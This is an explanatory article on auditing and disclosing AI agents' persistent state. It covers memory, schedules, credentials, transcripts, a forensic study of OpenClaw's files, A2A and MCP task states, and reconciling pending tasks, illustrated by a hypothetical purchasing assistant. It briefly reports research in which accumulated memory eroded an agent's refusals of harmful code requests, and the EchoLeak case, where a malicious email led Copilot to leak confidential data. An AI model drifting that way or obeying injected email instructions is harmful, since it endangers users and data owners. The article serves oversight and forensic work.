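# Auditing and disclosing the task queues, memory and persistent state of AI agents

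## What a deployed agent keeps, and who may need to see it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over many steps. People use agents to write software, do research and buy things online. Many agents also keep material between runs, such as notes on past work, a schedule of future work, passwords, permissions and half-finished jobs. This material is called persistent state, and it can affect what an agent does months later. Auditing an agent's state means examining this material and any surviving logs to establish what the agent did, what it can do and what it is due to do next. Disclosure means giving such material, or an account of it, to people outside the organisation that holds it.

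In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined the files that OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, leaves on a computer. They knew of no earlier forensic study of a personal AI assistant.

### The model, the scaffold and the loop

An agent is built around a language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. The model takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot open an email or move money by itself. Ordinary software around the model, the scaffold (often called a harness), assembles the model's input, runs the tools and saves the results.

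*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold puts the user's request into a prompt, together with standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and a description of the machine it runs on. The model then returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

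The model keeps nothing from one pass to the next. Codex resends the entire conversation with every request, and the model works only from its weights and the text the scaffold sends. That text must fit into the context window, the maximum amount the model can process at once. When a conversation exceeds a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which is called compaction. The shorter version includes an encrypted item that the customer cannot read.

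Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that splits an agent into a scaffold, a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) and a session log of everything that happened. If the scaffold crashes, a new copy loads the log and resumes from the last event. The log outlasts both the running program and any single call to the model. The scaffold may trim or rearrange events before putting them in the model's context window, so even a complete log may not be enough to determine what text the model received when it acted.

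### Why the weights do not explain the behaviour

Stored state can make the same model behave differently at two firms, and can make one firm's agent behave differently in June than it did in January. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on persistent state, contrasts an agent that carries state across tasks with an assistant that answers a question and forgets it. The assistant can make an error that doesn't last, but an agent that keeps state can act on an outdated preference or a lapsed permission months later.

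An experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gives an idea of how large the effect can be. The researchers let an agent built on the model Qwen2.5-72B accumulate memory, without retraining the model, while it worked through a standard set of programming problems. Its refusal rate on a separate set of requests for harmful code fell from 46.3% to 11.9%. When the researchers instead let the agent's workflow evolve, meaning how it arranges the steps of a task, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. This is one older model on one kind of task, and the size of the drop may well not carry over to current systems. But a safety test run before this agent had built up its memory would have greatly overstated how often it would refuse harmful requests afterward.

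*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports a comparison closer to office work. Two versions of an agent, one with a searchable memory and one without, processed the same ordinary emails in the same order. The version without memory consistently committed fewer safety violations. The researchers caution that their running totals also reflect changes in the mix of emails, so the totals cannot establish that the risk rises as memory accumulates.

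The weights still matter because the model selects the action, and it does so with some randomness. Gruber and Hilgert point out that the same request can have different outcomes as memory, files and tools change, and that even identical inputs can produce different traces. An investigator who recovers the exact state can narrow down the explanations, perhaps to a few, but may not be able to settle on one.

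### A purchasing assistant

A hypothetical furniture maker runs an AI purchasing assistant, which a scheduler starts at 2 a.m. each night. The assistant reads new emails from suppliers, looks up its stored records on each supplier, including bank details, and adds payments to a queue. The firm's bank makes the payments in the morning, but the bookkeeper must first approve any above €10,000.

The furniture maker is the deployer because it wrote the instructions, connected the mailbox and the bank account, and rents the model from a provider. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls an agent stateful if it preserves information across turns, and adaptive if it also updates that information from experience. The assistant is adaptive because it changes its own records when, for example, a supplier writes to announce a new account number.

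### Who holds which state

*Always-On Agents* counts task ledgers, permissions, credentials, standing commitments and trigger conditions as persistent state, along with memory, which gets most of the research attention. It warns that treating all of this state as "memory" hides obligations that attach to the other parts. The table sorts the main kinds of state by who usually holds them.

| Kind of state | Usual holder | In the example |
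|---|---|---|
| Task queue: work that is waiting, on a schedule, with another agent or subject to approval | Deployer, or the model provider if it hosts the schedule; the user, for an agent on a personal computer | The nightly wake-up; payments not yet made |
| Memory store | Deployer or model provider, depending on the product | Suppliers' bank details |
| Permissions and credentials | User or deployer grants them; a provider's vault may store the secrets; the tool host has its own record of access | Mailbox login; authority to pay |
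| Configuration: instructions, model version, list of tools | Deployer, with some parts under the provider's control | The €10,000 limit |
| Checkpoints: saved working state, such as compacted conversations and machine snapshots | Whoever runs the scaffold or the machine | A night's work that stopped halfway |
| Transcripts of past runs | Deployer, provider or both, for different periods | The step-by-step record of each night |
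| Effects on outside services | Tool host or third-party site | Emails on the mail server; transfers at the bank |

Who holds an agent's stored state depends more on the product than on the kind of state. Anthropic sells memory in two forms. *Memory tool* describes one in which the model only requests file operations and the deployer's own application carries them out on storage the deployer controls, so Anthropic never has to store the files. In its worked example, a user wants help with a customer's ticket, and the agent lists its memory directory, finds one file of service guidelines and another of refund policies, and reads the guidelines before offering to help write a response. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes the other form, which comes with the hosted service and has audit logs and scoped permissions. A regulator who wanted the furniture maker's stored bank details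 would have to find out which form the firm had bought before deciding whom to ask.

Schedules can move to the provider as well. Under Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments*, the deployer sets the times, and Anthropic's service starts the sessions and records each attempt, including those that fail. Credentials may be stored in yet another place. Anthropic keeps many of them in a vault outside the sandbox, and a separate program fetches them when the agent needs them, so the scaffold never handles them. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes extending the vaults to the keys that command-line tools use. This is sensible security, but somebody who inspected only the scaffold would not learn everything the agent could access.

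A deployer could hand over every instruction it wrote and still leave out part of the text the model received, because the model's provider may control some of it. When a deployer switches on the memory tool, Anthropic automatically adds a passage to the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the model's input) that tells the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else. In Codex, Bolin explains, OpenAI's server controls the system message and decides how to arrange the first parts of the prompt.

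Transcript retention periods vary widely. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company stores responses from its main interface for 30 days by default, but keeps conversation and agent records until the customer deletes them. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company does not retain prompts and outputs by default, except for a group of models that require 30 days, but keeps transcripts from its hosted agents until the customer deletes them. Transcripts available through its Compliance API can last six years, even for sessions that ran on a user's own machine. Customers of either company can also apply for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store eligible prompts and responses after returning an answer. The deployer's copy may then be the only one, although if Anthropic's safety systems flag material, the company can keep it for up to two years. These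 terms also change. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported a 30-day default at Anthropic, so an investigator needs the terms that applied at the time of the incident.

Companies other than the deployer and the model's developer may also handle an agent's data. If a customer reaches Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company processes the data under its own rules. An agent's vendor may also keep its own records. *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, a reply on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, explains that Cursor stores transcripts and machine snapshots for its cloud agents, outside the zero-retention terms that cover the language model. Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion* likewise describes a record of the agent's work that is separate from the messages in the customer's Slack workspace. Many agents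 reach their tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. OpenAI treats MCP servers as third parties with their own retention policies.

Some relevant facts may not appear in any agent logs. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent working in a web browser, whose snapshots may not reveal whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session. Users may also be the only ones who know which accounts they connected and how they set up their machines.

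### Monitoring, audit, forensics and disclosure

People look at agent state for different reasons, and a record that is good enough for one purpose can be useless for another.

Live monitoring is used to decide, while the agent runs, whether someone should step in. The deployer or the model provider usually does it, since they can stop a run. At the furniture maker, a monitor might raise an alert when a payment is about to go to an account the firm has never used. Monitoring can work with a narrow view of the current action, and it need not leave much of a record.

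A periodic audit takes place even if nothing has gone wrong. The auditor checks whether the agent's permissions, memory, pending work and record-keeping match what the deployer has approved or promised. A business customer may want an audit before it signs a contract, and a regulator may want one to check compliance. An auditor could discover, for example, that the purchasing assistant can change a supplier's bank details without anyone's confirmation, even though every payment so far has been correct.

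Forensic investigators work backwards from an incident to establish what the agent did, in what order, with what information, and on whose authority. Gruber and Hilgert describe the central difficulty as comparing what the agent did with what its user "requested, knew, or intended". A victim needs the findings to recover a loss, a court to assign responsibility, and the deployer to prevent a recurrence. Unlike a monitor, an investigator has only the evidence that survived.

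Disclosure concerns what the holder of the evidence must or should tell a victim, a customer, a regulator or the public, and in how much detail. Ezell and colleagues propose two tiers because agent logs contain a lot of personal and proprietary information. An incident report would contain the exact model and system version, basic facts about the tools, and logs with the sensitive parts removed. Developers and deployers would separately keep fuller records, such as complete inputs and outputs for every component and the state of each tool before and after use, and give them to investigators on request.

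Their example of what happens without the second tier is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a malicious email could expose confidential data. Public advisories described what happened, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. That may be enough for a customer who only wants to know whether the product is safe to use again, but an independent researcher who wants to know why the agent complied would also need the logs, the reasoning traces and the details of the defences, which the advisories left out. Public incident databases do not supply these details either, because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions.

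These purposes can also conflict. If the furniture maker chooses zero data retention to protect its suppliers' information, it removes a copy of the record that a supplier might later need.

### The wrong account

One night in March the assistant pays a timber supplier's invoice for €8,400 into an account that isn't the supplier's. Nobody notices until the supplier rings three weeks later to ask where its money is. If the model provider deletes its copy of the responses after 30 days, the firm has nine days left to ask for it.

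An auditor who took on the case would want to know:

- What was in the task queue that night, and who or what had put each item there?
- Which permission allowed the payment, who had granted it, and was it still meant to be in force?
- What bank details did the memory store contain for this supplier before, during and after the run?
- If the details changed, did the change come from an email, an employee, or the assistant's own earlier work?
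- What text was in the context window when the model requested the payment?
- Had anyone changed the model, the instructions or the tools in the preceding weeks?
- Do the transcript, the scaffold's logs, the mail server and the bank agree about the sequence of events, and could someone have altered or deleted any of these records?
- Would the assistant have paid the same account if one stored note had been different?
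- Are there more payments to that account still waiting?
- Whom does the firm have to tell, and which records can the supplier, a regulator or a court obtain from each company that holds them?

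## What can be recovered from one agent's own files

An investigator can answer several of these questions from the agent's own files if the agent saved the relevant information and it has not been deleted. Gruber and Hilgert worked out what these files contain for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its owner's computer or on a rented server.

OpenClaw's scaffold is its central program, the gateway, which runs continuously and receives messages through services such as Telegram and WhatsApp. The assistant can send emails, control a web browser, manage a calendar and run commands on the machine. It can also start subagents, temporary helpers that each handle part of a job. Because the owner hosts the scaffold, everything it saves is on a disk that an examiner can copy. That makes OpenClaw easier to examine than an agent whose files are on a provider's servers.

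### How the researchers catalogued the traces

Gruber and Hilgert first read OpenClaw's source code without running it (static code analysis) to learn where the program might store data. They then set up a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with Debian 13, a version of Linux, and took an image, or complete copy, of its disk. They installed OpenClaw version 2026.2.2-3 and performed one action at a time, such as completing the setup, sending a voice message, adding a calendar event or starting a subagent, and took another image after each action.

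In their notation, an action σᵢ moves the system from state qᵢ to state qᵢ₊₁, and the difference between the two images, δᵢ, contains the traces of that action. A script listed every file or folder that had been created, deleted or renamed, or whose contents or timestamp had changed. The researchers filtered out changes caused by Debian's background activity, then opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed.

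An investigator can use the resulting catalogue to infer what kind of action produced a given file. The researchers also released a tool that merges OpenClaw's logs, transcripts and configuration changes into a single timeline.

### Settings and permissions

Nearly all of OpenClaw's data is in one hidden folder, `.openclaw`, in the user's home directory. The main configuration file, `openclaw.json`, records the model, the messaging channels and the permission settings. OpenClaw also keeps older copies of this file, each with the date of its last change. An investigator can estimate which settings applied at a given moment from the most recent copy dated before it, and can compare successive copies to see what changed. If the furniture maker had built its purchasing assistant on OpenClaw, these copies might show that somebody had switched the model or opened a new channel shortly before the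 payment.

The agent's instructions are in ordinary text files. `SOUL.md` describes its personality and safety limits, `TOOLS.md` describes the local setup, such as server names, and `HEARTBEAT.md` lists things for the agent to check periodically. Other files contain passwords and access keys for the model provider and the messaging services. Some of these credentials may still work when an examiner copies the disk, so the copy needs protection.

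An investigator will find it harder to establish exactly which tools the agent had. The session index sometimes lists them by name, but it omits the full descriptions the model received and the tools' code. Gruber and Hilgert also found that this part of the index did not reliably persist. OpenClaw's runtime logs list the tools available at the start of a run but don't identify the session, so an investigator has to match each log entry to a session by time.

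### Transcripts

The session transcripts contain the most information. Each line is a record with its own identifier and the identifier of the previous record. A transcript includes the user's messages, the model's replies, any reasoning that the provider returned, and every tool call with its arguments. Each tool call shares an identifier with its result, so an investigator can match a command to its output and sometimes tell how long it took and whether it succeeded. The transcript also shows where the model changed and where OpenClaw compacted the conversation.

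Telegram messages include the sender's name, account number and the time, so an investigator can often trace a tool call back through the model's reasoning to a particular person's message. Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting actions into four groups: those the user ordered directly, those the agent inferred from an ambiguous instruction, those the agent started on its own, and those whose origin can't be determined from the evidence.

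Transcripts contain more than the user saw. With some model providers, OpenClaw forwards only the text marked as the final answer, without the reasoning and tool details. An owner could therefore truthfully say they never saw a command, even though the transcript on their own disk records it in full.

A subagent's transcript can also be misleading, because it labels the main agent's instructions as coming from a "user". Someone who read only that file could think a person wrote them. The main agent's transcript shows where they came from, because it records the task given to the subagent and the identifier of the subagent's session.

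### Memory, schedules and delegated work

OpenClaw stores memories in a text file for each day the agent saves something, and in a curated file called `MEMORY.md`. The scaffold inserts the curated file into the system prompt, and the agent has standing instructions to read the two latest daily files at the start of a session. Another file, `USER.md`, contains facts about the user, such as their time zone and current projects.

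A memory file on disk shows only its current contents. An investigator can sometimes recover earlier versions from the transcripts, which record what the agent read from a file or wrote to it. However, if the bookkeeper had used a text editor to change a bank account number in a memory file, the agent's transcript would not show the edit. At most, it would show a different number the next time the agent read the file.

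OpenClaw stores the time and instructions for each scheduled job in one file and keeps a separate history of each job's runs and outcomes. If the history shows a run with no user message just before it, the agent was probably acting on its schedule. A job can run inside the main conversation or in its own session, so an investigator has to look for the resulting actions in both places. A small registry records which subagent received each delegated task and when it started and finished.

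### What disappears, and what OpenClaw never saves

OpenClaw writes its runtime logs to a temporary folder and deletes files older than 24 hours, a limit fixed in the code. It deletes them when it starts or when its logging settings change, so an investigator who restarts OpenClaw to see how it behaves could destroy the logs. This would remove the lists of available tools and a second record of tool calls that an investigator can compare with the transcript to detect tampering. In the furniture maker's case, where nobody noticed the payment for three weeks, the logs from that night would probably be gone.

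Entries in the registry of delegated runs can disappear even sooner. Depending on the settings, OpenClaw removes an entry either as soon as the subagent finishes or later, by default 60 minutes after creating the entry. However, the subagent's transcript often remains on disk, and the main agent's transcript still records the delegation.

Whether deleted conversations can be recovered depends on the product. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the index but leaves the transcript in the same folder, with ".deleted" and the time added to its name. An examiner who relied on the index would miss the file, while one who listed the folder's contents would find both the conversation and the time of its deletion. In a test of the ChatGPT app on an iPhone, Dakota State University (2023) found that removing the app also removed its stored conversations, leaving little more than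 the app's name in a system database.

OpenClaw never saves the context window, the complete text it assembles for the model, and this is the most important gap when explaining a decision. The session index may list which workspace files went into the prompt and how many characters came from each, but the list can be missing or cover only the latest state. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks AI evidence by how quickly it vanishes and places the assembled context window second, behind only the working memory of the chips that run the model. If nobody records the context window at the time, it is usually lost when the request ends.

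An investigator can approximate the missing text from transcripts, memory files and configuration copies, but this works better for some sessions than for others. *RealClawBench* (2026) is a set of test tasks drawn from real users' OpenClaw sessions. The raw sessions could not be used directly, partly because they could depend on files in the user's workspace or leave the user's intent unstated. *RealClawBench* therefore uses only sessions whose intent could be recovered and whose starting state could be reconstructed. Investigators of an incident can't choose their sessions this way.

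The record of the model's reasoning is also incomplete, because OpenClaw can save only what the provider sends. The providers of Claude and Gemini send summaries, along with encrypted data that the owner cannot read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but caution that a model's stated reasoning often omits the cues that influenced its answer, so a clear summary may still leave out the real reason for an action.

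### One request, two possible traces

Repeating an action under fixed conditions did not always leave the same traces. When the user asked for a reminder, OpenClaw could create a scheduled job or add a note to `HEARTBEAT.md`, a text file that the agent reads periodically. An empty list of scheduled jobs therefore would not prove that the user had never asked for a reminder, and one could still be pending in `HEARTBEAT.md`.

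Gruber and Hilgert identify three reasons why an agent's behavior can vary between runs. The model generates text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and a different tool. The scaffold builds the context window from memory and workspace files, which may differ slightly between runs even when the user's request is identical. Outside services can also return different responses at different times.

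The configuration files, credential stores, folder layout and patterns of file creation stayed the same across the researchers' runs, while the agent's reasoning, the order in which it used its tools, and the memories it wrote varied. So an examiner can know where OpenClaw would store a scheduled job but can't predict whether a given request would create one. The study does not report how often each outcome occurred, so an investigator can't use it to estimate how likely a reminder was to become a scheduled job.

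### Five classes of evidence

Gruber and Hilgert sorted the files into five classes, which they call planes, to make their catalogue useful for other agents. A file can belong to several planes, and a transcript contributes to all five. They then compared OpenClaw with the published findings on AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building teams of agents, and on ChatGPT's mobile app, which Dragonas, Lambrinoudakis and Nakoutis examined in 2024.

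| Class of evidence | OpenClaw | AutoGen | ChatGPT mobile app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition: how the agent reached its choices | Reasoning text and model changes in transcripts | No reasoning; occasional fragments of model responses in the computer's working memory | No reasoning on the phone; the model version only |
| Identity and configuration: what the agent was and could do | Settings, instruction files, credentials | Agent definitions and instructions in the user's script; traces of installation | Preferences, account details, custom instructions, login tokens |
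| Knowledge and recall: what the agent knew | Memory files, user profile, search index | Nothing lasting on disk | Saved chat history |
| Communication: who exchanged what with the agent | Messages, attachments, channel settings | Encrypted network traffic | Messages, voice recordings, uploaded files |
| Actions and effects: what the agent did | Tool calls and results, job histories, delegated runs | No structured record | Almost nothing beyond the conversation |

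The AutoGen column comes from Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2024), in *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen*. They gave a pair of agents three small tasks on a Windows 10 virtual machine: writing a program that counts prime numbers, drafting a sales email for car insurance, and giving examples of code that might crash a program. After the agents exchanged three messages, the researchers stopped the run and examined the disk, RAM and network traffic.

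The disk showed that someone had installed AutoGen and when, and the network traffic showed encrypted connections to OpenAI's servers. Model responses survived in working memory, but not consistently across the tasks. Microsoft had deprecated AutoGen's logging function, so little of the agents' conversation reached the disk. Walker and colleagues could recover the user's first prompt from the script, but they could not reliably tell whether a person or an agent had written later ones. The study is also dated, since Microsoft's *AutoGen* page now directs new users to a successor product.

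All the AI-related evidence from AutoGen and ChatGPT fitted into the five classes, which the OpenClaw researchers take as support for their scheme. The support is fairly weak, because the two classes that most distinguish an agent from a chatbot, reasoning and actions, were empty or nearly empty for both products. The detailed evidence for those classes therefore comes from OpenClaw alone. Some of AutoGen's blanks may also be there because Walker and colleagues did not set out to find reasoning or structured records of actions. The five classes work well as a checklist, but an empty row does not prove that a product keeps no such evidence.

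### Other machines and other agents

Gruber and Hilgert tested only Debian, partly because people often run OpenClaw on cloud servers and because the recommended way to install it on Windows uses a Linux layer. They expect OpenClaw's own files to be the same on other operating systems, but the traces those systems keep to differ. They did not examine working memory, network traffic or companion devices such as phones, or test how long the evidence survives. *Ex Machina* (2026), a study of AI companion apps, did combine copies of devices with intercepted network traffic.

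OpenClaw's code also changed quickly during the study, so an investigator should check the file locations and deletion periods against the version on the machine. I expect the 24-hour and 60-minute figures to change first.

Other agents keep similar records in different places. Intrinsec's *AI Agents X Digital Forensics 03*, a short guide from a security firm, describes the files that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code leaves on Windows. A history file contains the user's prompts, and separate project files contain the agent's responses, tool calls, working folder and model. The guide also describes a history file for OpenAI's Codex that contains the user's prompts but not the model's responses. An examiner who read only the history file for either agent would learn what the user asked for but not what the agent did.

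Claude Code deleted its local session logs after 30 days by default, according to Willison (2025), although users could extend this in the settings. *Lab Notes* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, points out that an examiner can collect these logs from the computer without Anthropic's help, but that anyone who controls the computer can alter or delete them.

A record may be missing because of a software bug rather than because someone deleted it. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026), a study of bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, includes cases where the software failed to save a session or lost the agent's state between runs. An investigator would have to rule out such a bug in the installed version before treating a gap as suspicious.

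Not everyone with a reason to examine these files can get them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify the OpenClaw study as a "grey-box" investigation, in which the examiner has the deployed system's records but not the model's weights or training data. The furniture maker would have roughly that access if it ran its own agent. The unpaid timber supplier would start with its own emails and bank statements. To see anything else, it would need the furniture maker's cooperation or a legal right to the records.

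## Pending tasks and the permissions they will run under

When the timber supplier rings about its missing money, the furniture maker's most urgent job is to find any other payments to the wrong account, because it can still stop those that haven't gone out. It needs a complete list of its purchasing assistant's pending tasks. It also needs to know what permissions each task will run under, since these may differ from the ones the assistant had when it created the task.

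### Where pending work waits

The simplest pending task is a scheduled job, which consists of an instruction and a time to run it. Gruber and Hilgert describe how the time in OpenClaw can be a single date, a fixed interval or a calendar rule such as "every weekday at 2 a.m.". A repeating job has no natural end, so an inspector can only list the runs due before a chosen date. A calendar rule can omit the time zone, in which case the inspector has to find out which one applies.

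A message queue is a program that holds requests until another program, called a worker, is free to handle them. In a common design, the queue deletes a request only after the worker confirms that it has finished. If the worker crashes first, the queue gives the request to another worker. This protects against lost requests, but if a worker crashes after sending a payment and before confirming it, the firm can pay twice. Many queues also move requests that fail repeatedly to a separate dead-letter queue, where they may stay for weeks until somebody releases them.

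Durable workflow engines, such as Temporal, manage jobs with many steps. The engine saves the result of each step, so after a crash it can continue from the first unfinished step. A workflow at the furniture maker might check an invoice, wait ten days for the delivery and then pay. No program has to be running during those ten days. An inspector who looked only at active programs would miss the pending payment, which exists as an entry in the engine's database.

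An agent can also delegate a task to another agent or to a slow tool. It then keeps an identifier for the task while the work happens on someone else's computer.

Finally, an action may be waiting for a person's approval. OpenClaw can hold risky tool calls until someone authorises them, much as the furniture maker's larger payments wait for the bookkeeper. A held payment can sit for days and then go out as soon as she approves it.

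One purchase can pass through several of these systems. The schedule starts the assistant, the assistant puts a payment in the queue, and the approval rule holds it. An inspector who added up the entries could count the same payment two or three times.

### The life of a delegated task

Two public protocols, Agent2Agent (A2A) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), define what a delegated task looks like. A2A is for handing work from one agent to another, and its current version was frozen on March 12, 2026, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026).

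If the purchasing assistant asks a haulage company's agent to collect a load of timber, the haulier's agent can reply with a message, which ends the exchange, or create a task. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a technical reference, defines a task's possible states. The task is "submitted" once the haulier's system has acknowledged it and "working" while the agent processes it. If the agent needs a collection date, the state changes to "input required", and if it needs a login, to "auth required". The task ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected", which means the agent decided not to do the work. A ninth value, "unspecified", covers a task whose state is unknown.

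Ghumare explains that A2A treats the haulier's agent as opaque, so the furniture maker sees the task's states and results but not the agent's tools, memory or plan. An auditor with full access to the furniture maker's systems could learn that the task was "working" on a certain morning, but would have to ask the haulier what the agent was doing.

MCP's version of tasks is newer. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in July that tasks had moved from the experimental part of the standard to an optional extension. The extension's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, defines five task states. If the furniture maker's bank offered a payment tool through MCP, its server could answer a payment request with a task that has an identifier, a creation time, the time of the last update and a lifetime. The assistant would then check the task's status at intervals. The server alone determines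 whether a request becomes a task, so the same tool might create a task for one request and answer another directly.

| Situation | A2A 1.0 | MCP tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged, not yet started | Submitted | No separate state |
| In progress | Working | Working |
| Needs an answer | Input required | Input required |
| Needs a login or authorisation | Auth required | No separate state |
| Finished | Completed | Completed |
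| Ended with an error | Failed | Failed, but only for protocol errors |
| Stopped before finishing | Canceled | Cancelled |
| Agent declined the work | Rejected | No separate state |

In MCP, the "completed" status includes tasks in which the tool ran but returned an error, because MCP reserves "failed" for errors in the protocol itself. If the bank's tool refused a payment because the account number was invalid, the task could be "completed" with the refusal inside its result. The number of completed tasks may therefore exceed the number of payments made.

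An MCP server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task, but it does not have to stop the work. The agent's own software may delete everything it holds about the task as soon as it sends the request. The furniture maker could therefore cancel a payment, receive an acknowledgement, keep no record of the task and still find the money gone the next day. It would need to confirm with the bank that the payment had stopped.

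When a task is marked "input required", the server's question may go to the user or to a model, so the status doesn't prove that a person was involved. An inspector who wants evidence of human approval has to find out which one answered.

The state an inspector sees can also differ from the task's actual state. The AI vendor Corti offers its A2A service through more than one interface, and the REST interface reports both "rejected" and "auth required" tasks as "failed", with a descriptive message. A rejected task is over, but one waiting for a login can still resume. Someone counting tasks through the REST interface could therefore mistake a resumable task for a finished one unless they also read the messages.

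### Making the inventory

An inspection of pending work has four steps:

1. List every place where work can wait.
2. Copy the contents of all of them as of one stated time, including the time zone.
3. Match each item to the request that created it.
4. Compare how many tasks were queued, started and finished over a period.

To list an agent's pending tasks, the inspector should begin with whatever can start the agent or act on its behalf: schedulers on the firm's machines, schedules at the model provider, message queues and their dead-letter queues, workflow engines, approval lists, and the servers of outside agents and tools. The agent's own account of its pending work is useful for comparison, but it can omit anything outside its context window.

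A2A's listing function can filter tasks by conversation, state and time of the last status change, and it also returns a total. An inspector can, for example, request every task that is still "input required" and check that the number received matches the total.

MCP had a function for listing tasks until this year. Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, explains that listing required a reliable way to match tasks to clients, which became harder when the protocol stopped keeping sessions. The specification presents the removal as a privacy gain, since a badly restricted list could expose one customer's tasks to another. The removal also makes auditing harder, because auditors can now look up a task only if they already have its identifier.

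Auditors can look for the identifiers in the data saved by the agent's software, because the specification advises saving them so that the software can resume after a crash. The identifiers may also appear in transcripts. When the software requests a task's status over the web version of the protocol, it must put the identifier in a header, which lets intermediate servers route the request. If the firm's proxy records that header, its logs would list every task whose status the software requested. Such a list needs protection, because a server may treat possession of an identifier as permission to use the task.

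An auditor should collect MCP tasks early, because a server may delete a task once its lifetime has passed and then report that no such task exists. The specification's examples use lifetimes of one minute and one hour, and Vaswani's demonstration uses five minutes. A server can set a much longer lifetime or no limit, but an auditor who arrives three weeks after a payment is unlikely to find the associated task.

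The sample A2A servers in Ghumare's guide keep tasks in working memory, which is fine for a demonstration. A firm that copied the sample into its real system would lose its task list whenever the server restarted.

### Matching tasks to requests

Each A2A task can have a context identifier, which groups the tasks and messages of one conversation, and a message can reference earlier tasks. The standard fields of an MCP task contain no link to the user's request, so the inspector has to find the tool call in the agent's transcript and work back from there. The original request for a scheduled job may be months old.

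Timestamps can help with doubtful matches. An MCP task includes its creation and last-update times. A2A records the time of the current status but has no standard field for when the task began, so the start time has to come from messages or logs.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a more direct method. Every record would contain one identifier shared by the whole chain of events and another for the preceding event, so an auditor could trace a payment back to the instruction or approval that led to it. According to the paper, ordinary logs often contain only an entry such as "payment executed", without the approvals or delegation behind it. The proposal is an early draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, so auditors can't expect to find these records in existing systems.

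Pending tasks that match no recorded request deserve the most attention. An unmatched payment could come from a forgotten schedule, an instruction hidden in an email, or a request in a transcript that someone deleted.

### Comparing the counts

Over any period, the numbers should satisfy

open at the start + created = ended + open at the end,

where "open" includes tasks that are waiting, running or held for approval. Suppose the furniture maker had 14 open payment tasks on Monday morning and created 61 during the week, making 75. By the following Monday, 58 had completed, 4 had failed, someone had cancelled 2 before they started, and 9 were still open. That accounts for 73 tasks, and 2 are missing.

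The number of starts can help account for the two missing tasks. The 58 completed and 4 failed tasks must have started. If 2 of the 9 open tasks are running, that makes 64 starts, but the worker's log shows 67. The three extra starts could be retries of known tasks or include the two missing ones. If the bank's statement then shows 59 transfers against 58 completed tasks, at least one transfer has no matching completed task. The inspector can look for that transfer, which might be a duplicate from a retry or a payment made by a missing task before its record disappeared.

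Counting status updates instead of tasks would give the wrong totals. A2A can send updates to a web address the customer chooses, and Ghumare advises the recipient to expect duplicates. Totals can also match by accident, for instance when one task has vanished and someone has added an unauthorised one. Counts can quickly reveal a problem, but only matching tasks by identifier can show that the list is complete.

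### Why copies from several machines can disagree

Suppose the furniture maker's payment queue is on one machine and the worker that handles it is on another. An inspector copies the queue at 9:00:00, while payment 17 is still in it. The worker takes payment 17 at 9:00:03, and the inspector copies the worker's records at 9:00:05. Payment 17 now appears in both copies. If the inspector had copied the worker's records first and the queue second, payment 17 would have appeared in neither copy.

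Copying both machines at the same moment wouldn't fully solve this, because their clocks may differ by a few seconds and a payment travelling between them is on neither machine.

A snapshot is consistent if, whenever it shows that one program has received a message, it also shows that another program has sent it. A message that has left the sender but hasn't arrived must appear in the snapshot as in transit. Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), showed how to take such a snapshot without stopping the system:

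1. One program saves its own state, then sends a special message, a marker, on each of its outgoing connections before it sends anything else.
2. When another program receives its first marker, it saves its own state, records the connection the marker came from as empty, and sends markers on all its outgoing connections.
3. Each program records the messages that arrive on its other incoming connections after it saved its state, until a marker arrives on each of them. Those messages were in transit.
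4. The snapshot is complete when every program has received a marker on every incoming connection.

If the queue's machine starts the process while it still holds payment 17, it saves its state, sends the marker, and then sends the payment. The worker receives the marker first and saves its state without the payment, so payment 17 appears once, in the queue. If the worker starts the process instead, the queue might send payment 17 just before the worker's marker arrives. The queue then saves its state without the payment and sends its own marker. The worker receives payment 17 after saving its state but before receiving the queue's marker, so it records the payment as in transit, and the payment again appears once.

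The combined result may not match the system at any single instant, but it is a state the system could have passed through during the snapshot, which is good enough for counting tasks. The method requires every program to cooperate and every connection to deliver messages in order and without loss. A small firm is unlikely to have markers built into its payment software, and its bank won't add them on request.

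The practical alternative is to pause. The firm stops its schedulers, refuses new requests, lets running tasks finish, copies everything and restarts. During the pause, task lifetimes keep running down, and a queue may treat a paused worker as crashed and give its message to another worker. Letting running tasks finish could also send a payment the firm is trying to stop, so the firm should freeze suspicious payments first.

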